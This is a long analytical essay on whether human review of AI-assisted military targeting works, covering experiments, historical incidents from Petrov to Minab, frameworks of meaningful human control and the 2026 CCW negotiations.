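The experiment has limits as a guide to war. The participants were not experts, nobody was trying to deceive them, and the software was much simpler than today's. Most importantly, in the defendant tasks people saw only the seven facts the machine had. A patrol leader may have information the machine lacks, such as that the man on the roof is a hired watchman. The study therefore fairly tests whether people judge unfamiliar evidence better than a machine, but not what they can contribute when they have evidence of their own.

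A common proposal is to let the machine decide cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,586 questions. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and choosing between the two by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. The questions on which the model was least confident were also hard for people, who got 28.4% right on their own, compared with 37.7% for the model. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's score to 38.3%, but mainly because they adopted correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, their improvement was not statistically significant.

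### Overrides in courts and companies

Judges who set bail have evidence of their own, since they can see the defendant and hear the lawyers. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes research on judges in one American city who received an algorithm's recommendation but could override it. Nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released, just as nobody sees what would have happened if a cancelled strike had gone ahead. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used a method that allows for this. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

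Private information can be valuable, but most of these professionals either lacked it or misused it. If everyone can override the machine, the results will reflect the whole group, not just its best tenth. Identifying the best tenth requires records of outcomes, which courts have for the defendants they release but armies may not have for the people they strike.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations had workers who left sooner. The managers may have had aims other than keeping staff, but the result gives little reason to think that their exceptions reflected better knowledge of the applicants.

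Recommendations can also change how much blame a person risks for a decision. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright attributes this to judges risking less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended it. An officer who approves a recommended strike may also risk less blame.

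Laws and guidelines often assume that a human check works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents on such checks. Washington State, for instance, lets agencies use facial recognition for some purposes if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them. Green argues that, as a result, officials who trust the check may adopt a faulty algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, and blame the employee who was meant to oversee it when it fails.

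The first crowd shows how this could happen in war. A reviewer raises the value of striking the flagged men from −177*B* to −99*B*, an improvement over using the sensor alone. But if the army would never have used the sensor without a reviewer, the value would otherwise have been zero, so the promise of a check made the result 99*B* worse.

Green criticises checks in which people judge individual outputs as they appear, but does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. Green would put the main safeguard before the algorithm is used. An agency would first have to produce evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed human check works, and then win public approval. Green's evidence comes largely from civilian settings and from before modern language models, and some human checks do work, as the bird photographs and the best tenth of the judges show. It is therefore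 reasonable to ask an army that proposes to rely on a human check for evidence about the particular officers, machine and conditions involved.

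## What do real operations show?

Armies publish very little about how well their officers check machines in routine use, so outsiders learn mostly from journalists and inquiries into disasters. The four cases in the table predate today's AI systems, and each is well documented, both in what the machine showed and in what the people believed.

| Case | What the machine showed | What the people believed | Time they had | Result |
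|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Five American missiles on their way | A false alarm | A few minutes | No report of an attack |
| USS *Vincennes*, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code | A fighter descending to attack | Under four minutes | 290 people dead on an airliner |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | Two allied jets, labelled as enemy missiles | Enemy missiles | About a minute in the first case | Three allied airmen dead |
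| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | Live video, with no label | A bomber loading explosives | About eight hours | Ten civilians dead |

### From Petrov to Kabul

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre in September 1983 when a new satellite system signalled one missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had been far from certain, but had reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and had not trusted the new system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

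Petrov's reasoning was statistically sound. Suppose the system raises a false alarm one night in 1,000, never misses a real attack, and the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is still only about 1%. If only one real attack in 20 would begin with as few missiles as the system reported, while every false alarm would show that few, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. Software could do the same calculation, but nobody had given the Soviet system the information Petrov used.

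The crews of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, faced a similar problem in Iraq in 2003 and made the opposite choice. The system classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar and, ten days later, an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, says that the crews trusted these classifications over human observations that contradicted them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the crews' training had taught them to trust the software. It also noted that Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with some 41,000 allied flights. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile alarms would have been allied aircraft. (Many flights never came near a Patriot, so this is only an illustration.)

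It is not clear that anyone decided to fire at the F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. On this account, the error was less in trusting a classification than in not knowing what the system would do next.

Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the *Vincennes* had good data and misread it. The American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iran Air Airbus took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the climb correctly, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had probably distorted how they read the data.

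Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and it displayed altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. People who describe this as a crew overruling a correct machine are therefore only partly right. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had followed the same aircraft and correctly judged that it was no threat.

Analysts had plenty of time before the Kabul strike. Three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed one for about eight hours and watched men load it with water containers, which they mistook for explosives. The missile killed an aid worker and nine others, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed the strike for the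 Pentagon, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and no targeting algorithm appears in the public findings.

Eight hours of video gave the analysts more chances to correct their mistake, but also more innocent behaviour to misread. An image classifier might not have helped, because it could recognise a container without identifying its contents.

### How often people misidentify civilians

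Estimates of how many civilian casualties result from such mistakes vary widely. Azmat Khan of the New York Times obtained the Pentagon's records of more than 1,300 reports of civilian harm from its air war in Iraq and Syria, and published her findings in 2021. The Pentagon blamed misidentification in only 4% of the cases it accepted. At the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and these accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. On those figures, these incidents harmed more than twice as many people on average as other incidents did. For Afghanistan, Larry Lewis, who worked on several official studies of civilian casualties, has put the share of casualties caused by misidentification at roughly half.

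The Pentagon's figure may be low because a military that never visits the site of an attack can't easily find out that someone it counted as a fighter was a civilian. All the figures are evidence that better identification would save lives. But in most of the remaining incidents, the attackers hit their intended target and also killed civilians who were there, so perfect identification would not have prevented those deaths.

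### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's army has used at least two AI-based systems in its targeting in Gaza since October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender deals with people. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from an April 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They made four main allegations:

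- Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.
- The army knew that about one in ten of the people marked had little or no connection to a militant group.
- In the first weeks, the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

If the second allegation is true, confirming the target's sex would have caught hardly any errors, because nearly everyone on such a list would be a man, including those the software had marked by mistake.

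The army denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must examine each target independently before an attack. The two descriptions of the software may be compatible, since a database that combines sources can also be used to rank people. But the accounts conflict over what the officers did, and nobody has published the records that could settle the disagreement.

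Later accounts dispute how much the software contributed to civilian deaths. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on the first day of the war the army authorised mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. That supports Georgia Tech's view that lax rules mattered more than automation bias, because officers following those rules could kill up to 20 civilians in a strike without deferring to a machine.

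The length of the list did not make 20-second approvals unavoidable either, so if the officers' account is accurate, somebody chose that speed. A large army could have found a hundred officers to review the names. Working ten hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days, although this would have delayed strikes and some of the information would have gone out of date.

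### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System merged intelligence in one display, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposed weapons and routes. Klare adds that commanders could use it with Anthropic's Claude to produce ranked target lists. The New York Times (2026) reported more cautiously that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, as saying that humans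 would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

The pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent checking a target. According to former officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), fixed sites such as bases come from a list compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike.

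That process failed on the first day. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed between 156 and 182 people, depending on the source, most of them children. The school, which had its own website, was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images that Amnesty International analysed show that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times.

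US officials have acknowledged little. In May, Cooper told Congress only that the incident "correlated" with a US strike, and he called the site an active base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime, according to NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes a passage in which the mission attributed recklessness to the United States. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the US government had not answered the mission's requests for information.

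The explanation for the mistake comes mainly from leaks. Citing press reports, 25 senators wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst entered the note in a tool not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites anonymous sources who claim that senior commanders bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the warnings were built into the software for developing targets and that, according to the sources, commanders ignored them for "expediency".

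Accounts differ on AI's role. Klare writes that the site ended up on an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but he also says that AI's role is unclear and that the outdated maps are the most likely cause. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and the old list. The later leaks fit Albergotti's version better because, in them, the mistake comes from records that were years out of date. They don't show whether Maven moved the site up the list or sped up the strike. A general submitted findings to Cooper's command in April, but Sing Tao Daily (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper, reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the November elections.

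If the leaks are accurate, Minab resembles the *Vincennes* more than the Patriot cases, because the software gave a valid warning and people disregarded it. A person had also noticed the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the error, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet would have revealed the school. That is plausible but untested, and a program that relied on the same database would have repeated the mistake. Several reviews offer little protection if they all start from the same wrong entry, as the human reviews apparently did.

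Nobody knows how many other mistakes were made. According to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, Cooper told senators that his command had one active civilian casualty investigation "from 13,629 munitions" and had looked into no other allegations. The Miami Herald reports that the New York Times had verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. Cooper later said that his staff had reviewed those 39 incidents over a weekend and linked only Minab to an American strike. One in 13,629 is therefore the rate of investigations rather than errors. If 0.5% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, there would be 65 mistaken strikes.

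### Options the software never shows

Even a commander who correctly assesses every recommendation may miss a better option that the software left out. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, calls this the triage trap. It differs from automation bias because the commander never sees the alternatives to what the software recommends.

Suppose a militia relays its radio messages through two masts, and destroying either would cut its communications. The first stands beside a block of flats, where a strike would be expected to kill eight people, and the second stands in an empty field. Software estimates a 90% chance of destroying the first and 85% for the second, ranks them by that figure alone, and shows the officer only the first. The officer confirms that it is a military objective, judges that eight deaths are not excessive for such an important target, and approves the strike.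 Both judgements may be correct, but striking the second mast would have avoided the expected deaths and been only five percentage points less likely to succeed.

Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I is meant to prevent this. It requires an attacker who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. An officer who does not know about the second mast cannot make that choice, so in effect whoever designed the ranking has made it.

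In a training exercise Talbert describes, an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A man left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head down, and the system ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches elsewhere. An analyst later recognised his walk in the footage, which was possible because the recording still existed and another sensor had suggested that he had left. An enemy who learns what the software ranks low can exploit it, and Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces.

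Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, and the 2019 note about the Minab school apparently disappeared from view without AI being involved. But a commander can ask a staff officer which options they rejected and why. A commander using software can find this out only if its designers made it keep and display the alternatives.

### Too many lawful targets

A second effect of decision-support systems is that they help armies find more lawful targets, which would be true even if every recommendation were correct and the officer could see all the alternatives. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, point out that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets but never requires them. Armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or reach them all. In Shereshevsky's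 illustration, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day.

Fifty strikes a day is 18,250 a year. If each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and that is not excessive for any of the targets, then going from 100 strikes a year to 18,250 raises expected civilian deaths by the same amount without a single violation. A reviewer who blocked every unlawful strike would not reduce that total, because commanders apply the proportionality rule to each attack and not to all of them together.

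The numbers are plausible. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that a new system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. But a longer list tends to include less important targets, and officers who apply the proportionality rule strictly should reject more of the strikes on these. How well this protects civilians depends on the officers, who disagree widely about what harm is excessive.

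Shereshevsky says that the argument is theoretical. Nobody knows whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without such software, or would attack as many targets as its analysts could find. The list of bases in Iran, which people compiled over decades, shows that a large supply of targets does not depend on AI. As one remedy, he and Shany consider presuming that a software-assisted strike is unlawful if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians. He acknowledges that a defender might respond by placing more fighters among civilians.

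### What selected cases can prove

These cases became famous because something went badly wrong or, with Petrov, nearly did. Nobody holds an inquiry when an officer approves a correct recommendation or rejects a bad one. Successful automation also attracts little attention. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they would. Uneventful launches like these are also evidence about human control, but they don't appear in lists of famous cases.

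A few cases are enough to refute a general rule. The Patriot shootdowns show that operators do not reliably catch a machine's mistakes, and Petrov's decision shows that people do not always defer to a machine. Inquiries can also uncover causes that experimenters would not have thought to test, such as an altitude display that did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, or a note in an unconnected database.

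The cases cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, because nobody has counted how often each was right. Many of the witnesses also have an interest in the answer. Much of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from Petrov, and the Pentagon, which intends to keep using Maven, has a reason to prefer human error as an explanation. The casualty studies come closer to measuring an error rate because they cover hundreds of incidents, but they cannot compare people with machines, since nobody has given a machine the same scenes that people misread.

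## What does meaningful human control mean, and what have states agreed?

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude control that exists only in form, such as that of an officer who approves whatever the software recommends. The phrase entered the debate in 2013, when Article 36, a British campaign group, began to argue that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Many governments took up the phrase. It moved the argument away from the definition of an autonomous weapon, on which they could not agree, and was vague enough for governments with different aims to support.

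In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any real sense. Researchers have also tried to define control by what it requires.

### What control requires

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre looked at how people control existing weapons and listed three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that their control is effective. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard so high that hardly anyone in past wars would have met it, since it would reveal little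 about autonomy. Artillery crews, for example, often fire at targets they cannot see.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based their 2018 account of meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility. It sets two conditions, tracking and tracing, for the whole system, including the people, rules and institutions around the machine. Tracking means that the system must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and that someone must be able to verify this (quoted in Kozlovski, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, 2025). In practice the system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for what it does.

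Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, define control by three roles that people must keep: catching failures that engineers did not foresee, being accountable if the weapon breaks the law, and deciding, as moral agents, whether to use force against people. The amount of control needed to fill these roles varies with the weapon and the setting. Because nobody can fully predict how a weapon will behave, they would require a high level of control by default and allow less only for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on.

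### An officer with 20 seconds

Suppose an officer spends about 20 seconds on each target that software recommends, and approves them all. Her decisions are conscious but hardly informed, so she seems to fail Horowitz and Scharre's test. She could pass if colleagues had already spent an hour checking each target and she was only confirming their work.

The system as a whole could satisfy tracing even though the officer's approval adds nothing, because tracing needs only one suitable person. That person might be the general who set the pace and knows how often the software is wrong. Kozlovski discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018 with a safety driver on board. Naming the driver as the responsible person would not have been enough for tracing, because the driver would also have needed suitable training and a realistic chance to act on that responsibility.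 The officer has no such chance if she cannot see the intelligence behind a recommendation.

It would still have to satisfy tracking. If a man on the list sold his phone last month and neither the software nor the procedure would reveal this, the system does not respond to an obvious reason for sparing him. The arrangement fails more directly on Amoroso and Tamburrini's account, because an officer with 20 seconds cannot catch the failures she is there to prevent.

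### A munition over a small patch of sea

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose a commander launches one to search a small patch of sea for two hours and sets it to attack only enemy warships. The commander cannot recall it, and nobody approves the specific ship it hits.

In 2025, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chairman of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, asked governments whether people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and attacks a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The philosopher Susanne Burri had already given a reason to think they could. Burri argues that a conscientious commander will use an autonomous weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible, and that a commander who uses it anywhere else is to blame.

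How well such limits work depends on time and traffic. If civilian vessels enter the area at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance that at least one enters during *T* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*T*).

If a vessel enters every 100 hours on average, the chance that at least one enters is 2% over two hours and 9% over nine. Nine hours is the longest that Israel's Harpy NG, a radar-hunting munition, can circle. In a busier channel, with a vessel every two hours, the figures are 63% and 99%. A vessel that enters is in danger only if the munition mistakes it for a warship. A short flight over a nearly empty area therefore gives the commander considerable control over the outcome without any later decision. But she has to know how often vessels enter, and if an enemy has started to hide among fishing boats, the calculation relies on a rate that nobody has measured.

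A commander who knows the weapon and the shipping in the area can meet Horowitz and Scharre's requirements here. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy completely, because the warship's crew might surrender after the launch, and the munition could not recognise the surrender and hold fire. Sari's view that nobody can verify a target until the weapon has identified it also counts against relying on limits alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept the munition, but only if states had agreed to make an exception for it, which the commander could not do herself.

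### An accurate system that nobody can explain

Suppose instead that a system identifies fighters very accurately in tests, but nobody, including its developers, can tell why it picks a particular man. A commander who knows its error rate knows how reliable the weapon is, but knows very little about the man it has picked. Horowitz and Scharre require "enough" information but don't say which kind matters.

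Accuracy does not show that the system satisfies the tracking condition either. The system might flag men because they live on a certain street, which would work well while the fighters lived there, but it would flag the new tenants after the fighters left. Someone who could see that the system was relying on the street would know that it was responding to the wrong reason.

Kozlovski points out that the framework's tracing condition does not specify what counts as understanding a system's capabilities. Knowing how the system usually behaves might be enough, or the person might need expert knowledge of its inner logic. The condition is deliberately vague so that designers in different fields can adapt it, but this leaves this case undecided. In one of Kozlovski's examples, a human-resources executive named Herbert rejects an applicant on the advice of an accredited hiring program. The program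 is biased, but Herbert has good reason to think it is not. Kozlovski cites philosophers who argue that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination, because he did not know what he was really doing. An army that gives its officers a certified but unexplained targeting system could put them in the same position.

Campaigners seem to ask for less than a full explanation of a system's choices. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition that wants a treaty, told the Geneva talks that users' "functional understanding" of a system is a key component of meaningful human control. It linked this to draft measures on clear interfaces, instructions and training. An army could provide all three even if it couldn't explain the system's individual choices.

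Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to check the system even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, because machines make different ones. Researchers have tricked image classifiers into labelling a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, errors that a person would notice at once. This argument assumes that people can catch some errors that machines miss, but not that people are better overall.

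### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection applies to tracking and tracing in general. Both conditions rely on reasons, but when people weigh the reasons for and against an action, those reasons may not favour any single option. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination.

If a strike would kill a senior commander and is expected to kill ten civilians, the reasons for and against it may not settle whether to attack. In that case, a machine set to strike and a machine set to hold fire could both be responding to every relevant reason, so tracking would not distinguish them. Whoever had to answer for the strike could list the reasons in its favour, but those reasons would not explain why the army attacked instead of holding fire.

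Officers disagree widely about proportionality, which may mean that such cases are common or that some of the officers are wrong. An army could adopt a rule, such as holding fire whenever the reasons are evenly matched, and make a named commander answer for it. That would meet part of the objection, but somebody would still have to recognise when the rule applies.

### Three official standards

The United States avoids the word "control". Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American diplomats said that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level suits every weapon and situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard does not require manual control of the weapon, but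 people must decide how, when, where and why to use it. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

The Geneva talks produced a phrase that combines both ideas, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A working paper by 44 states (United Nations, 2025) noted growing agreement on it. Human Rights Watch (2025) described it as related to meaningful human control, and Human Rights Watch (2026) told a later consultation that the substance matters more than the term.

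The draft became weaker over time. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 version that would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without such control. By December 2025 the draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated only that control "is needed" for compliance with the law and that states "should" ensure it. People would take most of the measures it listed before launch. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and keep the system from significantly changing its own mission. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself. The munition at sea could meet that last condition without a radio link.

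The ICRC uses the term "meaningful human control", but explains what it requires through bans. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as warships but not houses that fighters are using. Since 2021 it has also wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

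The table applies the three standards to the earlier cases.

| Case | US directive (2023) | Geneva draft (December 2025) | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer with 20 seconds | No minimum time for approval | Outside the draft if the system cannot attack without her | Outside the proposed bans on autonomous weapons |
| Munition at sea | Allowed after senior review | Allowed if its effects can be anticipated and limited | Allowed against warships |
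| Unexplained system that attacks fighters by itself | Allowed if it passes testing and senior review | Allowed if users understand its capabilities and limits | Banned |

None of these standards depends on people being better than machines at identifying targets. The December 2025 draft rests partly on the assumption that human control helps keep attacks lawful, but also on responsibility, because the law of armed conflict binds states and people, not machines. Its request that states reduce automation bias would be unnecessary if human judgement were reliable. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called for new rules on moral grounds, warning that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

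### The gap around decision-support systems

The Geneva draft applied to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It therefore did not cover decision-support systems, which it did not mention.

An earlier draft, from July 2024, also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36 (2024) welcomed this wording because it would prevent governments from evading the rules in bad faith. It might also have covered the case of the officer with 20 seconds. The wording had been removed by December 2025, so an army could now exclude a weapon from the definition by building it to wait for a click.

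According to a United Nations transcript, the chairman told delegates on 4 September 2026 that whether a system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or main function. A Patriot battery that can fire automatically would thus seem to count even while its crew approves every launch. To fall outside the definition, it would have to be built so that it could not fire without that approval. The chairman also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of ships that the attackers have picked out themselves, from a class of targets, such as enemy destroyers. If the attackers name only a class and the weapon works out which ships belong to it, the weapon falls under the definition, as the munition at sea would.

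It is harder to say whether a network counts as an autonomous weapon. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* warned that "an integrated combination" might cover only functions housed in a single unit, although armies may spread them across several. The December 2025 draft referred to a "functionally integrated combination", which appears to meet that concern. Under that wording, a platform like Lattice, which can pass orders to armed drones, might count as part of an autonomous weapon. Lavender would not count under either the officers' or the Israeli army's description of it.

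The American directive goes a little further in this respect, because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Their software may find, point out and rank targets as long as an operator selects the ones to attack. But a separate platform such as Maven, which serves many units and weapons, is not obviously part of any weapon system. The deaths in Gaza and Minab have drawn attention to human approval of targets on lists, but neither the directive nor the Geneva draft sets a standard for how carefully people must check such lists.

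### What states agreed in 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and last added a protocol in 2003. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Presenting it the following week, In den Bosch said the agreed elements include a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). This was the first time the group had agreed on a full set of elements. But Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and other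 states had insisted on changes to widely supported passages. To reach agreement, the group removed references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last two would have caused the most difficulty for an army using the accurate but unexplained system.

Governments also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide its form and methods. It added that autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons, which is nearly the opposite of the argument from human competence. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes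 at the last minute, and wanted the text to become the basis for negotiating a treaty.

Most governments that had taken a position wanted to go further, although the counts measure different kinds of support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that 130 states had at some point expressed support for a binding instrument, while 76 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Nine states abstained and five voted against. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) lists the five as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

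A week earlier, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a draft protocol. At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ran past its deadline into the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed to extend the work to 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group will draft an instrument over the two years and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia said existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. Under the consensus rule, their opposition was enough to block a treaty mandate.

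Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward", while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. The ministry has a point, since the earlier group only had to formulate elements and the next one must draft an instrument. But the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and any single party can still block a protocol in 2028.

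Supporters of a treaty could then negotiate one outside the CCW. Groups of states did this after the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, and concluded separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty.

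## Does the case for human control depend on people judging better?

A reason for human control is contingent if it would no longer apply once machines judged better than people. One such reason is that machines are poor at recognising surrendering soldiers, which engineers might fix. The objection that no machine should decide who dies would still apply even if machines had better sensors. Many people hold both kinds of reason, and it is not always obvious which one they rely on.

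### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its Claude models or lose its military work. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive gave the reasons in a public letter, Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defended the surveillance restriction by appealing to democratic values and the weapons restriction mainly by appealing to reliability. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not be trusted to show the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He had offered to help the Pentagon make such systems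 more reliable.

This is the argument from human competence, limited to today's models. Anyone who holds only this view should accept autonomous weapons once they are reliable enough. Amodei does not say how reliable that is, or whether he would measure it against a soldier's error rate or something stricter. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he also raised a concern that might remain even after the weapons become reliable. In a large army of drones, no human soldiers would decide whom to shoot, and somebody has to oversee whoever commands it. Soldiers can refuse to fire on their fellow citizens, but perfectly reliable drones might not, so this concern grows as the drones improve.

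Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it makes operational decisions, as Security Management reported. He did not argue that machines judge better. The assurance about human involvement depends on Pentagon policy, and the department's January AI memo apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

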